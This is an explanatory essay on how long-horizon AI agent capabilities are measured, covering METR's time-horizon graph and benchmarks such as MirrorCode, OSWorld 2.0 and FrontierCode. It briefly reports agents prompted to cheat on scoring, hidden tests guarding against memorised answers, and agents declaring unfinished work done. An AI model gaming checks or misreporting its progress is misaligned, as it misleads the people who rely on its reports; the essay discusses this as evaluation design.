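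To check whether the flat stretch was real, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their curves to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. They compared these predictions with those from a slightly better version of METR's formula, in which all models share the same slope. Both versions of their curves did better on all 12 measures of accuracy, although for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 period. Some of the revised horizons fell outside METR's original error bars. For the strongest models, the methods gave nearly the same success curves.

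So the finding mainly corrects the older part of the graph and leaves the exponential trend in place, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. They also gave each model a general ability score based on its results on all the tasks, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's graph therefore seems to be a good index of ability on these tasks, with values in minutes that are somewhat off for the older models.

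In some other fields, the time a task takes humans predicts AI success much less well. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on video understanding, where task length correlated little with AI success, and similar findings by Matthias Mertens and colleagues across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An evaluator could still calculate a horizon in such fields, but a longer one might not mean that a model had become much more capable.

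### Errors in the human times

Nguyen and Fithian assumed that the human completion times were sound. But for 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable set of successful human attempts and used an expert's estimate instead. METR's formula treats every time as exact, whether it comes from several people, one person or an estimate.

In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, which widened the confidence intervals for models' horizons by only 14%. Random errors partly cancel because some recorded times are too short and others too long. The shortage of long tasks seems to limit precision much more than noise in the individual times does.

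An error in the same direction on every task would matter more. Two people who complete the same task usually differ in speed by a factor of about 2.3. If METR's testers were all faster or all slower than typical professionals by that much, every horizon would be wrong by the same factor. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, estimated at 5 hours and 20 minutes, could then actually be 2 hours and 20 minutes, or more than 12 hours.

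The trend would hold despite this. If every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. On a logarithmic graph, the line moves up or down without changing slope. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, including those that counted failed human attempts.

An error that grows with task length could change the trend, though. One important possibility, which ErnestScribbler could not test, is that METR had stronger people working on its harder tasks. Suppose the people who completed its 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as typical professionals, while those on its short tasks worked at a typical speed. The 16-hour tasks would then take a typical professional 32 hours, and recent models would have improved faster than the graph shows. If experts had instead overestimated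 the length of the tasks that nobody completed, the graph would exaggerate the growth.

### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published a new METR task suite on November 20, 2026, to address the shortage of long tasks. The suite focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research and includes longer tasks and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the suite's figures for how long tasks take humans are estimates.

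Citing The Information, Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR had called its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, less than half that length. The results continue the exponential trend, in which the length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold per year.

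The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks, so the new figure of 3.6 months doesn't show a sudden acceleration. METR's original graph had a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025, or a little more than a threefold increase per year. With the January suite, the doubling time was about 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024.

The estimated human times are the main weakness. METR was right to add longer tasks, since its old suite could no longer measure the best models. But because most of the estimates are for long tasks, errors in them would mainly affect the newest models' results. If experts estimate 40 hours for a task that takes 20, a model at that level would appear one doubling, or 3.6 months, too far ahead. In January, METR revised the human times of 26 of the 155 tasks it kept from its first suite.

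A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had also seen no reason to expect difficulty to follow the same straight line for tasks longer than 30 hours as for shorter ones. If difficulty levels off again above 30 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a small improvement in AI could produce a huge jump in the horizon. If difficulty rises more steeply, a major advance might barely change the horizon. They recommend plotting every task's difficulty for AI against its human time to reveal such bends. Wrong estimates of human time would make that plot less accurate too.

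METR also included work that depends on judgment and is hard to score with code. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. This standard of success was realistic because the people scoring the designs were the ones who might use them.

The models had still improved. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This fits the staff's verdict if the bar was somewhat lower than what they would actually use. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

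These results are a good reason not to assume that progress on machine-scored tasks carries over to everything else, but they are much less useful for measuring a trend. METR had only a few judgment tasks, and work can improve a lot and still be judged "not useful". If the staff had rejected 20 designs out of 20, the true rate of useful designs could still be as high as about 14%. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", as Faisal reports. Putz expects that trends on them will remain hard to establish.

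### A number that is easy to misread

The time horizon became famous partly because it is measured in hours of work, a unit that needs no explanation. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many more benchmarks, but its points have no meaning outside the index. The New York Times has compared METR's graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Supporters of slowing AI down have also used the graph in their arguments.

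People can also read too much into time horizons because the unit is familiar. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours. Perhaps the most natural mistake is to think it means the agent can work by itself for two hours, but agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The total length of a job also doesn't matter if it splits into independent pieces. METR gives the example of 1,000 maths problems that take an hour each. Solving them one after another counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could do them at once. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that can be understood only by knowing the earlier ones.

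METR's time horizon is the length of software tasks that models complete half the time, but news reports often describe its doubling as a doubling of ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), for example, says that AI is getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another but not how much better, since a small step in score could reflect a large step in ability or the reverse.

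The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is a clear example of what Lewis describes, but his argument applies less strongly to the rest of METR's graph. Above 30 minutes, within the range the suite covered, difficulty rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of human time. Equal steps on that part of the graph therefore represent similar increases in difficulty, though no one can say that either step makes a model "twice as good".

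An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of an employee's work, though readers often assume it can. METR warns against this reading because its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and its human times come from people new to the project, who might be much slower than an experienced employee.

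Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the gap is large. In the week of METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports that the estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Naam then predicted METR horizons for the same models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The predicted horizons were about 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real-world estimate, and about 6 hours for Google, 41 times the real-world estimate.

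Naam's comparison is good evidence against using METR's graph to forecast office work directly, but the exact ratios are less certain. He converted his predicted horizons from another index, so they carry the errors of both measures. The company figures may also measure human time differently. In METR's earlier test on its own code, one repair took a contractor 16 times as long as it took the code's maintainers. If employees judge the length of a task by how long it would take them, this difference alone could account for a good part of a 33-fold gap.

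Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. The widening is harder to explain by whose time the companies use, since a constant difference would not change the horizon's growth rate. It is also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding by Kwa and colleagues that models improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks. But the data cover only four months at one company, and the mix of work that employees give to models may have changed as the models improved.

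Publishing more than one number would prevent some of these mistakes. Nguyen and Fithian suggest a companion graph that plots each model's chance of success against its release date, with a separate line for each of seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. When two lines run close together, as those for 4 and 15 minutes do, readers can see that moving from one horizon to the other took little improvement. But this graph is harder to read than METR's and makes the exponential growth much less obvious.

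## How a long task can be scored by machine

METR's judgment tasks were hard to score because there was no correct answer to compare the work with. Code can score a long piece of work if the designer already has a correct result or can list conditions that any correct result must satisfy. Recent benchmarks base their checks on existing programs, the final state of a simulated office computer, professionals' past projects, and projects that the designers broke on purpose. Each method limits the kinds of work the benchmark can include.

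### Rebuilding an existing program

In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI built with METR, the agent has to write a working copy of an existing program. It can run the original on any input and see the output, but it can't read the source code or use the internet. It also gets the program's documentation and some example tests. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, cryptography tools and programming-language interpreters.

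The agent can organize its code however it likes, because the scoring software checks only what the finished program prints. The software copies the agent's code to a separate environment without the original program, runs hundreds or thousands of tests, and checks that every output exactly matches the original's. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent, so it can't pass by storing a list of expected answers. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the copy passes every test. It also told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded with the current scaffold.

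One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best copies passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one for a rarely used command that edits dates. Epoch AI considers this near-perfect, but the task is still unsolved under its strict rule.

Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to do the same. This is a guess rather than a measured time. The top of the range is 8.5 times the bottom, which is about three doublings, or 11 months of progress at the latest rate METR has measured. The result is good evidence that agents can do some projects that take people weeks, but the human time is too uncertain to place the model precisely on METR's graph.

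Attempts on the current leaderboard can use up to 10 billion tokens, 200 times the larger budget in AISI's comparison, and run for up to seven days. Each model attempts 15 medium and large programs three times in each of two programming languages, or 90 attempts in all. At gotree's price, the 90 attempts would cost about $22,600. One run on a very large task, without the seven-day limit, took 19 days and cost $2,600.

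Epoch AI announced the benchmark in June 2026 in its newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The original programs are open source, so models may have seen the code during training. Epoch AI tested for memorization and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they had partly memorized. Memorization therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

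This kind of scoring needs a complete reference program, and few software projects have one. People usually commission software because no existing program does what they want. Exceptions include moving an old program to a new language and writing a free replacement for a commercial product. But most projects start with a rough idea that changes when people see the first version. In MirrorCode, the agent can answer any question about what the program should do by running the original. MirrorCode is therefore a demanding test of building software to an exact specification, but it doesn't test deciding what to build.

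### Checking the final state of a computer

XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) around everyday and professional computer work. It has 108 tasks. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, and about two-thirds of the tasks require at least two applications or online services.

In one task, the agent has to file a travel expense claim. The receipts are in an email account, the card charges are on a banking site, and the employee's details are in an earlier claim. The agent also has a guide to the company's expense rules. While the agent works, an email arrives that changes what it should claim. If the documents are inconsistent, the agent should ask the user about the inconsistencies before submitting the form.

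Code then checks the final state of the computer and its online services against an average of about 27 conditions per task. An agent can submit the expense claim and still lose points for wrong details or missing documents. The order of the steps doesn't affect the score, which is realistic because an employer rarely cares about it. The steps an agent takes still matter for safety, which XLANG Lab reports separately.

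Some results are hard to check with code, such as whether an edited picture looks right or an email suits the situation. A model scores these by answering a list of yes-or-no questions. Its answers contribute 11.5% of the total score across the benchmark and at most half the score on any single task.

In June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available points. Running it cost about $72 per task, or $7,800 for the whole benchmark. In an analysis by task length, no model completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

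However, 44% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour were hard for agents. For example, a person can easily close a pop-up that moves around the screen, but an agent working from screenshots may click where the pop-up used to be. How long a task takes a person is therefore a weaker guide to its difficulty for agents here than on METR's software tasks.

Later scores are higher but hard to compare. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard page that also covers other benchmarks, lists Claude Opus 5 first on OSWorld 2.0, with 44.3% of tasks fully completed. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but Steel.dev, a site that tracks agents' results, describes that figure as a partial score on a subset of the tasks. Steel.dev also lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% and a full completion rate of 41.7%, on modified tasks with modified grading.

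As of early September, the official leaderboard hadn't changed since June 25, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). Fixed code makes a score easy to check, but outsiders still can't rank the models if each company runs a different version.

XLANG Lab gave up some realism to make the tasks repeatable. The agents use 31 websites that the researchers host, including copies of email, banking and team-chat services. Unlike live sites, these don't change their layout or block automated visitors. A model plays the user and can answer questions only from information prepared for the task. Only six tasks test whether the agent asks for help when it should, and only ten change while the agent is working.

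Who wrote the tasks may matter more. About 90% came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned each field's software from tutorials, documentation and their own experiments. Interviews with people in those fields produced good tasks but cost too much to use on a large scale. An annotator can copy the steps of a job from a tutorial without knowing which mistakes a professional would consider serious.

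### Matching a professional's past project

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from finance to engineering. More than 250 experts contributed the tasks, which are projects from their professional work that had taken them days or weeks to complete. About 10% of the tasks are public, and the researchers keep the rest private so that developers can't train models on them.

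The agent gets a description of the job, the input files and a remote computer with the software it needs. It must save its finished work in an output folder. The expert's result, or other reference material, is in a folder the agent can't see. A script compares the agent's files with this material and gives a score from 0 to 1.

Many of the scripts first check a condition that the work must meet to earn any points. In a manufacturing task, for example, the agent writes instructions for a machine that cuts a part. If the cutting tool would collide with something, the score is 0. Otherwise, the score depends on how closely the part's shape matches the reference. This gives credit for a slightly inaccurate part without rewarding instructions that a workshop could never use.

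Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, describes the scoring as fixed code rather than judgment by a model. This is true of most tasks, but in a minority a model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about things like video clips and rendered scenes, and code converts the answers into a score. Sun and colleagues reject any task that can be scored only by asking a model whether the result looks right.

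They also reject tasks without a checkable target. They wouldn't accept "Design an RPG game with monsters", but they would accept a task to reproduce a particular role-playing game, because code can run the original and the copy with the same inputs and compare the maps, characters and events. The accepted task is still large, but the agent doesn't have to invent a game that people would enjoy.

One public task is to turn a brief into a storyboard, a plan of the shots in a video. Part of the score depends on how well the agent follows the reference list of shots, although a director might be just as happy with a different sequence. Machine scoring works better for a legal task, calculating fees from a billing register, because there is a correct total. But this part of legal work involves little judgment about a client's interests.

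In the original *Agents' Last Exam* paper, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks, and no agent completed more than one of the 38 hardest. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 23.3% on the 105 tasks that run on Linux, compared with 82% on Terminal-Bench. Version 1.1 of *Agents' Last Exam* has 122 public tasks, and Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra first with 47.5%. Agents have probably improved a great deal since the paper, but the 24.0% and 47.5% results aren't directly comparable because the tasks changed.

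### Partial credit or pass and fail

Many of the 46 tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) are projects that the designers broke on purpose. In one, the agent has to repair software that finds heatwaves and droughts in climate data. Other tasks involve playing games or reproducing published experiments. The agent gets written instructions, files and a command line, and must produce a working project or a finished result. Code then tests the work, often on hidden data with complications such as renamed fields and missing values.

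Each task has several subtasks with scores from 0 to 1. If *r*ₖ is the score on subtask *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight, the score for the whole task is the weighted average:

*R* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

An agent passes the task if *R* is at least 0.95. Suppose three agents attempt a task with four subtasks, and the final report has twice the weight of the others:

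| Subtask | Weight | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the data files | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Calculate the heatwaves | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Handle missing values | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Produce a correct report | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Partial score** | | **0.6** | **0.6** | **0** |
| **Result** | | **Fail** | **Fail** | **Fail** |

Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't distinguish Agents A and B, which made progress, from Agent C, which made none. The partial score does, but it doesn't show a big difference between A and B. Agent A's work is correct up to the report, so a person could take over from there, whereas Agent B made mistakes at every stage, so someone would have to check all of its work.

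The partial score also depends on the weights. If the report had a weight of 6 instead of 2, Agent A's score would fall to 0.33 and Agent B's would stay at 0.6. The code would score both consistently, but their ranking would depend on how important the designer thought the report was.

Most real runs fall between complete failure and a pass. In the first version of the benchmark, 6.4% of runs passed, 30.8% scored below 0.05, and the other 62.8% earned partial credit. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks but scored 0.94 on one and about 0.9 on three more. The strongest model, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of the tasks but got full marks on only 19.6%.

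Partial credit can separate models that have similar completion rates. On version 1.1 of *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 30.3% of the tasks and MiniMax M3.1 Flash completed 29.5%. With partial credit, Snorkel AI gives GPT-5.6 Sol 48.4% and MiniMax M3.1 Flash 58.9%. The completion rate is more useful to someone who wants finished work with no further effort, while the partial-credit score may be more informative for someone who plans to correct the agent's work.

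Partial scores can also give earlier warning of progress. Suppose a task has 27 checks, about the average in OSWorld 2.0, and an agent has a 95% chance of passing each one. If the checks are independent, its chance of passing all of them is 0.95²⁷, or 25%. If its chance of passing each check rises to 98%, its chance of passing them all rises to 58%. Real checks aren't independent, because one early mistake can cause several failures. But the example shows how a small improvement in reliability can produce the kind of sudden jump in pass rates that Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid.

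### What the October version added

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) fixed defects in the original tasks, added 31 new ones and doubled the time limit to three hours. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 48.1% of the 77 tasks and had an average partial score of 0.69.

Thirty of the new tasks are like small versions of MirrorCode. The designers start with a working scientific or engineering program and show the agent how it behaves in six cases. The agent has to write a program that also gives the right results in three hidden cases. Across all models, the average score on these tasks was 0.22 with pass-or-fail scoring and 0.65 with partial credit.

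GPT-6 Astra passed 24 of the 30 tasks that come with examples of correct behaviour (80%), but only 13 of the other 47 (28%). The two groups also differ in other ways, so the examples may not explain the whole gap. Still, a designer could raise or lower a model's overall score considerably by changing the mix of tasks, and tasks with examples are much easier to make in bulk.

The new version also scores the work every 30 minutes, which shows how an agent's progress changes during a run. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below an earlier one, often because the agent had damaged a good position in a game or puzzle. Other agents were slow but kept improving, and 42% of successful runs passed after the first hour. With a one-hour limit, Tencent's Hunyuan Hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth.

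The longer limit makes reruns more expensive. Running GPT-6 Astra on the full benchmark costs about $30,600 at list prices, without discounts for repeated input. Across all the models, the third hour accounted for about half of the spending but only a fifth of the successes.

The tasks still differ from most ordinary work in having an instant and reliable check on whether the job is done. When an agent declares that it has finished, the software checks the result and lets the agent continue if the work doesn't pass. Of these declarations, 92% came in runs that never passed. In ordinary use, without that check, many of these agents would probably have handed over unfinished work.

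The tasks in the first version were also adjusted, using trial runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro, until they were difficult but solvable. This is a sensible way to avoid saturation, but the pass rate therefore doesn't represent how often agents would succeed on a typical sample of technical jobs.

### Whether long terminal tasks are deep

Designers often describe a task as long because agents take many steps to complete it. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea and found that the number of steps reflects an agent's habits as much as the task.

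They distinguish a task's work from its depth. Work is the number of operations the task requires, which they estimate from the number of lines in a reference solution. Depth is the smallest number of turns that must happen one after another. A turn is one reply from the model, which can contain many commands, and the model receives the results only after it has sent all the commands.

Renaming 500 files by a known rule takes many operations, but an agent can do it in one turn with a short script. Repairing a server can take many turns even if each repair is a single command, because fixing one error may reveal another that the agent couldn't have predicted.

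To estimate depth, Huang and colleagues told agents how many turns they had and stopped them at the limit. They used limits from 1 to 80 turns and recorded the smallest one at which either of two models passed. They sampled 734 tasks from six existing collections, four made by AI and two by people. The table covers the tasks that their main model could solve without a limit, and adds a new collection of their own:

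| Collection | Made by | Solved tasks | Median turns without a limit | Median depth | Depth of 3 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | AI | 94 | 5 | 1 | 100% |
| FACET | AI | 53 | 7 | 2 | 92% |
| SETA | AI | 91 | 5 | 1 | 98% |
| RST | AI | 58 | 7 | 2 | 79% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | People | 37 | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| TerminalWorld | People | 68 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Huang and colleagues' own | AI | 54 | 45 | 40 | 0% |

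At least half of the solved Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks needed only one turn, so a model could write every command in advance without seeing any results. Such tasks may still be difficult. Agents wrote about twice as much text when limited to one turn, which suggests that they planned more carefully instead of inspecting the computer as they worked. The steps may also depend on one another, as long as the model can predict what each one will do. But a high score on these tasks is weak evidence that an agent can keep responding to surprises for hours.

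Depth also helps predict which tasks are hard. In the two human-made collections, other models passed deeper tasks less often than shallower ones with similar amounts of work, although the relationship was modest (a rank correlation of −0.31). Once depth was known, the number of turns an agent took without a limit did not usefully improve the prediction.

The audit probably makes the existing collections look shallower than they are. A task has no depth estimate if no model can solve it, and the main model solved only 53 of the 210 tasks sampled from FACET and 58 of the 200 from RST. Some of the unsolved tasks may be very deep. Unsolved tasks matter less for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where 37 of the 39 sampled tasks were solved. The researchers also left out tasks that need specialized chips or large downloads.

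For their own collection, Huang and colleagues had an agent build 105 tasks inside real software, completing each part before it wrote the next. Each part includes a problem that can be found only by running the software, and later parts use the results of earlier ones. Code checks every part, and one failure ends the run. The best of six models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 47%.

Small differences in reliability compound over the parts of a task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88% of the parts it reached, and the weakest model, GLM-5.3-Flash, passed 74%. At those rates, their chances of passing six parts in a row would be about 47% and 16%.

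Huang and colleagues didn't measure the depth of MirrorCode, OSWorld 2.0, *Agents' Last Exam* or *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*. Some OSWorld 2.0 tasks must require more than one turn, because an agent can't respond to an email before it arrives. MirrorCode is harder to judge, because rebuilding gotree takes an enormous amount of work, but an agent can run the original on hundreds of inputs in a single turn. Measuring its depth would mean repeating the task under several turn limits, which is easy for a terminal task that takes two minutes but slow and expensive for one that takes 14 hours and costs $251.

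## What machine scores leave out

A machine score can mislead even when the task is deep and the scoring code works as intended, because the code may check only part of what makes the work useful. Scores also overstate or understate ability when tasks are tidier than real jobs, developers have trained models on similar tasks, the tests are wrong, or agents cheat.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

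The maintainers of an open-source software project decide which proposed changes to merge into the official version. They want a change to work, but also to be readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the code. Automated tests usually check only whether it works.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 real issues from two large projects, which had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions. It passed those tests in 38% of its runs. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

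| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Changes that passed the tests usually did their main job, but they were about as likely as changes that failed to have bad formatting or too few tests. No change was ready to merge as it stood. METR estimated that a person could get the passing ones ready in 26 minutes on average, a third of the time the original work took, so the agent's work was still useful.

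The sample was very small. Even if about half of all test-passing changes were ready to merge, METR would find none in a group of four about one time in 16. The reviewers also worked for METR rather than for the projects, and both projects have unusually high standards.

METR (2026) dealt with several of these weaknesses in a larger study in March. It paid four active maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed automated tests. Five models from 2024 and 2025 wrote the changes to address 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in Python projects. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

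The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR used this rate as its baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

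Some rejected changes had only stylistic faults, but others broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to fix the issue. GPT-5 wrote markedly lower-quality code than the Anthropic models did, a difference the tests couldn't detect.

METR doesn't conclude that models can't meet the maintainers' standards. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after a review, and better prompts might have prevented many of the faults. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the acceptance rates are probably too low for current models.

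The 68% baseline also shows that maintainers' scoring isn't very repeatable, even though their judgment is the standard real changes have to meet. They rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had accepted, perhaps partly because they couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks.

### Turning a maintainer's judgment into a score

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to capture this judgment in a benchmark that doesn't need a maintainer for every run. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, which Cognition released in June. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each.

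For every task, the developer lists the conditions a change must meet before they would merge it. A change that fails any of these "blockers" scores 0. Otherwise, it earns a weighted share of the points, some of which depend on less important qualities such as readability.

Code checks many of the conditions, including some that ordinary tests ignore. For example, it runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty program. Tests that pass there don't detect the fault. It also checks that the agent hasn't edited unrelated files. A model grades qualities such as readability. It can also adapt the tests to the agent's choice of function names, so that a correct solution doesn't fail just because it uses different names.

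In one task, the agent has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. Users would see the same text, so a test of the output couldn't detect the difference. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, but a real maintainer could probably get it fixed with one short comment, so work that scores 0 can be nearly finished.

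Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, while Muse Wonder fell from 47.0% to 24.3%. The new version therefore separates some models that had scored similarly.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This score isn't the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. An agent that met all the blockers on 60% of tasks and earned an average of 82% of the points on those tasks would score about 49%. The share of tasks on which an agent meets all the blockers can't be lower than its score, but it may be much higher.

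FrontierCode is more realistic than ordinary tests and cheaper to rerun than a review by maintainers. But Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent developers from training on them, so outsiders can't judge whether the blockers are reasonable. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a directory entry for the earlier version, is labeled "Not enough info". Maintainers who didn't write the criteria could provide a good independent check by reviewing the changes that pass, as METR had maintainers do for SWE-bench Verified.

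### Messy work and unstated requirements

Kwa and colleagues scored tasks for messiness, giving one point for each of 16 factors that applied, such as a changing environment or a need for information that nobody had given the agent. METR's longer tasks averaged about 3 points, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

A task gets points for messiness if code alone can't score it or if its instructions don't explain how the work will be scored. A designer who wants a fully automatic, clearly specified test has to give up those points. But the designer can still add mess by making the environment change during the task, as XLANG Lab did in OSWorld 2.0, where an email arrives while the agent is filing expenses.

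METR makes its tasks self-contained and well specified, partly for fairness, so that neither the agents nor the people it times need background knowledge. As of January 2026, none of the tasks involved ongoing interaction with a person. METR's Thomas Kwa points out that this makes very long horizons hard to interpret. If a model had a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether it could complete a three-year project alone or only with regular feedback from a manager.

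Cognition wants designers to leave some requirements unstated and score the agent on them anyway. It contrasts this with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent writes a faster replacement for part of a Python library. The instructions list the features the agent can leave out, mention an unusual case in how Python compares values, and describe both hidden checks, including the exact speed required. The task may be very difficult, but the agent never has to work out what the user wants.

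Someone who asks for a script to clear temporary files from one folder doesn't usually add that it mustn't delete files anywhere else. If a designer writes that into the instructions, the test can't show whether the agent would have thought of it. FrontierCode 2.0 therefore includes criteria for thoroughness. For example, when the instructions mention a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a closely related part, the agent is expected to fix both.

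An agent can fail a test of unstated requirements without having done anything wrong. The designer may have mistaken a personal preference for an obvious requirement. Unstated requirements also conflict with Anthropic's advice that everything the scorer checks should be apparent from the task description. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the description covers one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three, because the original programmer fixed all three together. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models often fixed the described fault but failed the task.

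A requirement seems fair if a competent developer would discover it from the instructions and the existing code. A second copy of a bug meets this standard if a quick search would reveal it. The two extra faults in the mathematical function don't meet it, because other people had reported them separately. The warning messages are a harder case, since some good programmers might see nothing wrong with the agent's solution.

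Designers could settle the hard cases by giving the same short instructions to several developers who haven't seen the criteria. If most of them miss an unstated requirement, designers should add it to the instructions or remove it from the criteria. Cognition already does part of this. Its researchers solve a random sample of the tasks, and each task's author writes an alternative valid solution to check that the criteria don't reject it.

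Another option is to let the agent ask a simulated user questions, as in OSWorld 2.0. A wrong guess is then more clearly the agent's error, because it could have asked.

### Training on whatever code can score

Even a fair and messy task has a weakness if code scores it, because developers can train models on similar tasks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, code scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the successful attempts more likely. A machine-scored benchmark has the same parts: a task, an environment and scoring code. A company can therefore build thousands of similar tasks to train on, even if it never trains on the benchmark itself.

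Kwa concludes from this that to make a gradable test that doesn't overstate real-world performance at all, designers would essentially have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies have, which is hard.

The argument depends on how far skills transfer. If training on gradable tasks improved all other work equally, a high score would still be a good guide to that work. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues tested part of this in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026). They trained an open model from the Qwen family on 363 long office-style tasks that used spreadsheets, calendars, browsers and other tools. None involved software engineering. The model first learned from successful runs by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and then from its own scored attempts.

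| Test | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 unseen tasks from the training collection | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon, work with many software tools | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4, calling software functions | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

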